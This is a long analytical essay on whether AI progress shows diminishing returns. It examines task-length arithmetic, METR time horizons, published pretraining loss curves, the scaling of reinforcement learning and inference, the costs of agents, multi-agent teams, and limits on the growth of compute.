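Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

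n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

Each row adds a tenth as many percentage points of accuracy as the row before, but the tasks become ten times longer. At high accuracy, task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

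Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. They then tested how well models carry out long tasks by giving each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't need to know or plan anything, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps.

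Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that *p* stays constant. This was partly because models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the text they were reading, which the researchers confirmed by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but letting them reason in writing before each answer largely did. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

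On real tasks, a model can also do better than the formula predicts, because it can find and fix its own mistakes. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step that fixes nine out of ten errors in time does as well as one with 99.9 percent accuracy that fixes none.

Under this formula the apparent plateau disappears, but returns to compute still diminish. If each program in CSET's estimates were one step in a larger project, a $1 billion model would complete 3.1 steps half the time, and a $1 trillion model would complete 6.6. A thousand times the money would only about double the length of the tasks. From $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase in budget would lengthen them by about 28 percent. This is a power law like the one for a car's top speed, but with a much smaller exponent.

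### Measured time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a range of real software tasks. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate by task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the following time horizon estimates.

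| Model | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

These figures fit the capability index well. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69·C − 4.58), where C is the index. This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each increase of about 0.19 in the index doubles the time horizon, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, although both measures describe the same models.

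Recent estimates are much less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and left few failures to estimate an upper bound from. According to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the estimate had risen to about sixteen hours by May 2026, for Anthropic's Mythos. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again noted that measurement is difficult. Time horizons have no limit in principle, but a test can't measure them well once its longest tasks become too easy.

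Marcus's main objection is that 50 percent success is a low bar. Under the formula for independent steps, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 percent, 70 minutes at 95 percent and 14 minutes at 99 percent. Someone who can't check the work may care more about the 99 percent horizon. But in this calculation all four horizons grow by the same factor when the model improves, so a higher bar shortens the horizon without changing how fast it grows. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's own charts for 50 and 80 percent success show similar rates of growth.

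Witkin also objects to METR's choice of tasks. METR needs tasks that a computer can score, so it leaves out work that requires judging what a good result would be. Few of its tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and none involve working with other AI agents. Another of Witkin's objections is that the group of people whose times set the scale is too small and unrepresentative.

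Data from inside AI companies strengthen these criticisms. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart implies. The time horizon at 80 percent success for OpenAI's internal work grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. Time horizons are good evidence that models have improved enormously at well-defined software tasks, but they probably exaggerate how quickly models have improved at ordinary work.

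### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how such abilities related to loss in the best models. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. He wanted AI companies to set shared limits, based partly on loss, and agree not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

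Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking solutions one after another. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rose from 40 percent for GPT-4 to 47 percent for this model, a smaller gain than most people would have guessed from the difference in ability.

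Pachocki didn't foresee it either, and writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even so, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, without saying what they will be.

Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it approaches its floor, but also expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence. This makes sense if intelligence depends on the share of the reducible loss that a model removes. Nobody knows where the floor is, so the following table uses three possible values.

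| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Share of the rest removed from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 29% | 17% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 55% |

If the floor is 0.65, the next reduction of 0.06 is worth almost as much as the previous one of 0.15. If the floor is far lower, the next reduction is worth about half as much as the previous one, or less. An unreleased OpenAI model has reached 0.732, so the floor is presumably below that.

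Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. One is that its floor is unknown. Another is that companies test on different text, so their figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Finally, it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

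*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Toby Ord worries that the change in slope may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of test text. If the training data of recent models happened to resemble that text more closely, loss on it would fall faster than the models improved in general.

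The way a model divides text into tokens can also distort the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in this method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method used 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have an 11 percent higher loss per token. The nearly flat stretch after GPT-4 might then hide a real improvement. But this wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the method changed again.

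Other companies' results offer some reassurance. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic measures loss on its own text, where it fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, with an unreleased model reaching 0.225 by November. Anthropic's curve therefore also steepened in 2026, though much less than OpenAI's.

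### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Anthropic published its losses in a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers loss alone a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The middle columns of the next table show the figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which IT之家 also reports with slight rounding. The last column adds the capabilities Ho and colleagues had estimated a year earlier, with the reasoning models at high settings.

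| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Capability (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so only losses from the same company can be meaningfully compared. A Claude loss of 0.279 therefore doesn't mean that Claude predicts better than GPT-4o.

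GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the gains at constant loss to large-scale reinforcement learning and concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

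Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, and its index isn't neutral. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of public research notes, the index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it gives more weight to programming and autonomous tasks than Epoch's version does. But Ho and colleagues' estimates rank all seven models in nearly the same order as Anthropic's index, and the two agree on the crucial comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3.

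Better prediction helped, but the later stages of training helped more in this period. In the table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both models without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, according to METR, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a 90-fold increase.

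The newer Claude models are a better test of Shukla's forecast than more MMLU-Pro scores. On Anthropic's index, its released models rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June 2026 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 later that year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a range in which Shukla's curve had already begun to flatten. The next generation was more than marginally better, without drastically more training compute.

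The same figures give less support to Pachocki's claim about larger leaps near the floor. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the index rose about 10 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. The rate was about 7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and about 6 from Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model, which scored 186.3. At OpenAI, too, the fall in loss sped up in 2026 far more than the rise in the index, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心.

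Neither comparison refutes Pachocki. Reinforcement learning contributed to all these scores, so nobody can say how many points came from lower loss. The models may also still be far from the floor, and a point near the top of the index may be worth more than one further down. If each point multiplies the length of the tasks a model can finish by a similar factor, as on Ho and colleagues' scale, adding 6 points to a model that can work for a day extends its tasks by many more hours than adding 10 points to one that can work for an hour.

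## Compute spent on reward training and longer reasoning

For most of their history, cars got faster mainly through more powerful engines. Developers of language models likewise put most of their extra compute into pretraining until 2024. They have since found two other large uses for it, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which let OpenAI's o1 and o3 be far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. If these uses start new performance curves, as the jet engine did for the land speed record, diminishing returns to pretraining need not slow AI down, although the new curves can flatten too.

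### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup with about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. In each attempt it writes up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and then a solution.
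2. A program checks the answers and scores each attempt, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score for the problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with positive values more likely, and the tokens in attempts with negative values less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the training stable.
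5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute inefficiently. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but here it may get only a single score after thousands of tokens. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

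### How a model spends more compute on an answer

A model can do only a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate results lets it spread a long calculation over thousands of tokens, check its work and try another approach. Reasoning that is 30 times as long takes roughly 30 times the compute.

Users can also run the model many times on the same problem and take the most common answer, or one that passes a check. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20. The extra attempts are of little use, however, if nobody can tell which one succeeded.

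Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning work together. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one. Anthropic's loss figures for the two models are identical, which fits that assumption. Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at the same length of reasoning. It also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of the improvement came from this extra length.

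Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models added about 1 percent to the cost of training, which a company pays once. Longer reasoning is a recurring cost, because using 30 times as many tokens makes every answer about 30 times as expensive.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students. Accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute spent on each answer in the other. The points in both lay close to a straight line, but the compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

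Ord inferred from the spacing that each axis covered about a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, and more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The next table shows what answers along the longer-reasoning line would cost if the cheapest cost one cent each.

| Accuracy | Cost per answer | Cost of each extra point | Cost of a million answers |
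|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.01 | | $10,000 |
| 50% | $0.10 | 0.3 cents | $100,000 |
| 80% | $1.00 | 3 cents | $1 million |

Both steps in the table are the same length on a logarithmic axis, although the second takes ten times as much compute as the first. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord makes the same objection to these charts as to those for pretraining.

Such a straight line also doesn't show that a model reasons well. Ord compares it with the scores in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 experiment that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Those scores also rose from about 20 to 80 percent in a nearly straight line when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic axis. For a single problem, raising the chance of at least one success from 20 to 80 percent takes only about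 seven times as many attempts. Raising the score on a whole benchmark by the same amount takes many more because its problems differ in difficulty, and most of the extra attempts go to problems that the model has already solved or has almost no chance of solving.

Ord suspected that o1 did better than brute force, but the charts weren't enough to show whether he was right. A steeper line or a higher plateau than older methods achieve would be better evidence. A method that only shifts the line to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor, but each further gain still multiplies the compute by as much as before.

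### The $3,000 puzzle

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, made the problem of cost more obvious. A preview version scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, while o1 had reached 32 percent. But to get that score, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as the cheapest version of o1. Each puzzle cost about $3,000, while a person with no training would have solved one for about $3. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 specifically for the benchmark.

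Ord estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about fourfold a year as methods improved and chips got cheaper. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes five years. He concluded that the o3 result showed what would be affordable around 2030 and that people were wrong to see it as three months of progress.

Many readers replied that the price would soon fall. Ord (2025) noted in April that the published cost estimate for the cheaper o3 setting had instead risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle. If the estimate for the expensive setting also rose tenfold, to $30,000, matching the human price would take between six and seven years at a fourfold annual fall, or four years at the tenfold annual fall that Sam Altman has estimated.

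OpenAI answered part of the criticism when it released the finished o3 that month. According to OpenAI (2025), o3 outperformed o1 at the same cost and speed, and it did better on the 2025 AIME at every level of spending. Ord had found this like-for-like comparison missing, though OpenAI chose the benchmarks for it. Part of the gain from o1 to o3 was therefore a real improvement in the model.

The comparison with a $3 worker also matters less for problems that no person can solve at any price. A company needs to pay for a mathematical proof or a drug design only once, and many people can then use it. High costs that would be a serious obstacle for an AI answering routine questions all day may therefore be acceptable for one that solves an important research problem.

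### Whether reinforcement learning levels off

On the o1 charts, the line for reinforcement learning is only about half as steep as the line for longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord infers that ten times as much reinforcement learning gives roughly the same gain as three times as much reasoning. Raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures for o3 fit this reasonably well. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold over the development of o1 and o3.

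These returns are poor, but reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because companies had spent so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same gain.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $101 million | |
| $10 million | $110 million | 1.09 |
| $100 million | $200 million | 1.8 |
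| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | 5.5 |
| $10 billion | $10.1 billion | 9.2 |

The first increase adds 9 percent to the total training compute, and the last multiplies it by more than nine. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the middle row, where the two kinds of training use equal compute. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford. He concluded in October 2025 that the gains reinforcement learning could bring for little extra compute were nearly over, and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

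Models have improved enormously since then, and the training compute of the 2026 Claude models shows that this took nowhere near a millionfold increase. Ord's estimate may still be roughly right if methods and models stay the same, but developers kept improving both.

Khatri and colleagues provide more controlled evidence on how reinforcement learning behaves when the model and the problems stay the same. In experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total, they found that accuracy followed an S-curve:

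R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C is compute, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value in some of the paper's runs, twice C_mid brings 80 percent of the possible gain, four times brings 94 percent, and ten times brings 99 percent. In the paper's longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

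A single run levels off, but developers can raise the ceiling. In one group of experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, although it slowed progress at first. A larger model overtook a smaller one after only a sixth as much reinforcement learning. The ceilings may also be partly due to the limited set of problems, since additional compute in these experiments meant repeating the same ones.

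Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis can fit the same training run almost equally well. They extended two runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming flattened. Steady early progress is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling lies, as with S-curves in other technologies.

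The same experiments suggest why the ceiling depends on pretraining. On a typical question, the model used 3.24 different solution strategies before reinforcement learning and 2.66 afterwards. After training, it usually solved more problems on mathematics benchmarks with one attempt at each, but fewer with 1,024. However, on the BoxNet puzzle, where the original model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

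Much of the training thus seems to make a model choose its existing good strategies more often. This helps someone who wants one reliable answer, but it can reduce the benefit of making many attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on pretraining, much as a better body shape lets a car go faster with the same engine. The jet engine is a poor comparison because jet cars replaced wheel-driven cars as record holders.

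### The cost of longer tasks

Additional compute also helps each model less as it approaches the limit of the tasks it can do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses a chart from METR to estimate an hourly cost for several models, which is the cost of having the model attempt a task it completes about half the time, divided by the time a skilled person would need.

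| Worker | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. He compares the best results on METR's chart to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

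Ord calls this only moderate evidence. The chart covered few models, and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high. The figures also date from 2025.

METR (2026) later measured the budget at which people become better value than agents, which are models that work on a task with tools. The task was to speed up the training program in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 beat people at small budgets, but their progress slowed, and people became better value once the budget reached a threshold of at most about $3,000.

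Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice would not double the gain. METR suggests this is because the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and on a second run it mostly looks for the same ones. A better model can find new kinds, so its progress continues for longer before slowing.

### Many agents at once

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained agents to divide up work and exchange messages. The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents mainly makes work faster, and the gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate." He sees logarithmic or worse returns in the best evidence from large teams. If he is right, even a billion copies of today's models might make few breakthroughs that a much smaller team could not.

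Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026), the largest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

*Agensh* (2026) tested teams on five large software projects, with six hours for each. The table gives the average share of tests that the finished software passed.

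| Agents | Tests passed | Points gained per doubling of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.5 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 2.9 |
| 128 | 28.8% | 1.1 |

Using 128 times as many agents raised the score by half. On one of the projects, the researchers tested up to 1,024 agents. The score rose by about 2.4 points per doubling up to 128 agents and by 1.4 points per doubling after that, so returns stayed positive but were a little worse than logarithmic.

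How agents work together also affects the curve. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that a single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks tested. Ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100. On 10 of 12 tasks, they also beat the best of 100 agents working alone, with the largest advantage where single agents rarely succeeded. On a task that involved writing a difficult mathematical proof in computer-checkable form, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19.0.

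This is evidence against the claim that more agents bring only speed. Understanding AI describes further evidence from a September 2026 paper by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, in which teams of agents outscored single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time. In *s³* (2026), groups of agents trained to cooperate through reinforcement learning outperformed the same number of separate agents. But *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of 260 configurations in which the benefit of coordination shrank as the individual agents got stronger.

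The most famous result from a large team of agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's research on such teams, gave most of the credit to the new model the agents ran on: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive.

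Economists often assume that a project's speed is proportional to the number of workers raised to a power λ (lambda), which is 1 if the work divides perfectly. Ord estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If that range held for 10,000 agents on this problem, they would have worked roughly 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent, but used 16 to 100 times as much compute in total. One agent would have needed roughly one to six years, if it could have solved the problem at all.

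## Why progress can be fast while each step costs more

Diallo's argument depends on diminishing returns, but also on premise 3, that compute and data can't keep growing, and premise 4, that nothing else offsets the rising cost. The chip industry offset falling research productivity for decades by hiring more researchers. AI developers have used more compute and better training methods to offset diminishing returns.

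### Effective compute and the pace of progress

A better training method reaches the same performance with less compute. Researchers account for both better methods and more hardware by measuring effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses four times as much physical compute as a year ago and its methods are six times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 24-fold.

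If returns to effective compute are logarithmic,

yearly progress = gain per tenfold increase × log₁₀(yearly growth of effective compute)

Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and estimated that ten times the compute added an average of about 0.39 units to their capability index. Growth of 24 times a year equals 1.38 tenfold increases, so the index should rise by about 0.53 units a year, half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By their conversion to time horizons, the tasks a model can complete would get about seven times as long each year.

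The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. This match doesn't confirm the formula, because Ho and colleagues derived the sixfold figure from the same trend. The formula is more useful for estimating what happens when one input changes. If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving sixfold a year, each year effective compute would grow by 0.78 powers of ten and the index by 0.30 units. Progress would slow by a little under half, and time horizons would triple each year.

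Returns diminish throughout this calculation. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 500 times as much effective compute, and another gain of that size takes 500 times as much again. But if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, each gain takes about two years.

Cars would have followed the same pattern if engine power had grown fast enough. If power had grown tenfold every year, top speed would have more than doubled every year under the cube law, even though each extra kilometer per hour took more power than the last. But the power of record cars only tripled between 2005 and 2025, while compute that grows fourfold a year triples in less than ten months. The cars' power grew about 6 percent a year, enough to raise top speed by a little under 2 percent a year.

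### How long compute can keep growing

The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That is roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that more than triples it each year. Diallo's comparison with nuclear plants that take 15 to 20 years to build suggests a much tighter limit than developers have met so far.

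For a while, the leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the share would probably still be less than half with Google's and Meta's AI labs included. But going from a quarter of the supply to all of it would raise the developers' compute only fourfold, which is one year of growth at the usual rate. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and data centers.

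Money is likely to limit the growth of compute within a few years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), after spending about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes, this 80 percent rise in spending buys about 2.5 times as much new compute. For new compute to grow fourfold each year, spending would have to nearly triple every year. Starting from $740 billion, spending would reach about $17 trillion in 2029, more than half of what the US economy now produces in a year.

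The International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). If compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase about a thousandfold in five years, so with only twice the electricity, chips would have to do hundreds of times as much calculation per unit of electricity. The agency also describes delays in connecting data centers to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. AI developers must also divide the available chips between training and serving paying users, and Epoch AI finds that demand from users is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

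Premise 3 is therefore probably right in the long run, even without considering the supply of text. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on AI forecasts, argues that the current expansion can last only a few more years, because continuing it after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. But the slowdown could be gradual. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold and methods still improved sixfold, the index would rise by 0.46 units a year instead of 0.53.

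### How fast training methods improve

That calculation depends on the sixfold figure, and estimates of efficiency differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Anson Ho, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023, or about 22,000 in total. It covered only pretraining, so its figure leaves out the later gains from reinforcement learning.

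The sixfold estimate of 2025 uses the capability index, which also reflects those later stages of training. Ho and colleagues subtracted the contribution of additional compute from the improvement of the best models and attributed the rest to better methods. The result depends heavily on how much of the improvement they attribute to compute. In the Llama 2 family, larger models were much better than smaller ones, so less of the improvement is attributed to methods, and the implied gain in efficiency is fourfold a year. In the Llama 3.1 family, size helped less, and the implied gain is 20-fold. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

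MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, a nonprofit research group concerned with AI risk, examined how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved capability level falls. For each of several levels, it tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least training compute. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across levels was about 60-fold.

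| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models, including later training | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching an existing level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Catching up may take so much less compute partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their estimate. Using the catch-up figure of 60-fold a year in the formula for yearly progress would also give an absurd result, with better methods alone raising the index by 0.69 units, more than the best models gained from methods and compute together.

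All these estimates miss some of the engineering that makes larger training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and developers connect more of them. If that work lets a company use the same share of its chips' capacity as last year, an outsider sees more compute but no improvement in methods. Premise 4 also leaves out this work.

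### Progress without much more training compute

The Claude models of 2026 give more direct evidence about premise 4. Most of them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

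GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. At fourfold growth a year, a leading model of mid-2026 would have used about 90 times as much, but these Claude models used less than five times. By the slope Ho and colleagues measured, five times the compute adds 0.27 units to the index, about a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 had to be better than GPT-5. On these assumptions, better methods gave its developers at least a 100-fold gain in less than four years.

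The figure of 100 is rough, because the slope comes from older Meta models and OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Some of the gain also reflects compute used elsewhere, such as for longer reasoning when a model answers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods. But outsiders who infer a company's training compute from the quality of its models may guess far too high. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes one such guess, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations.

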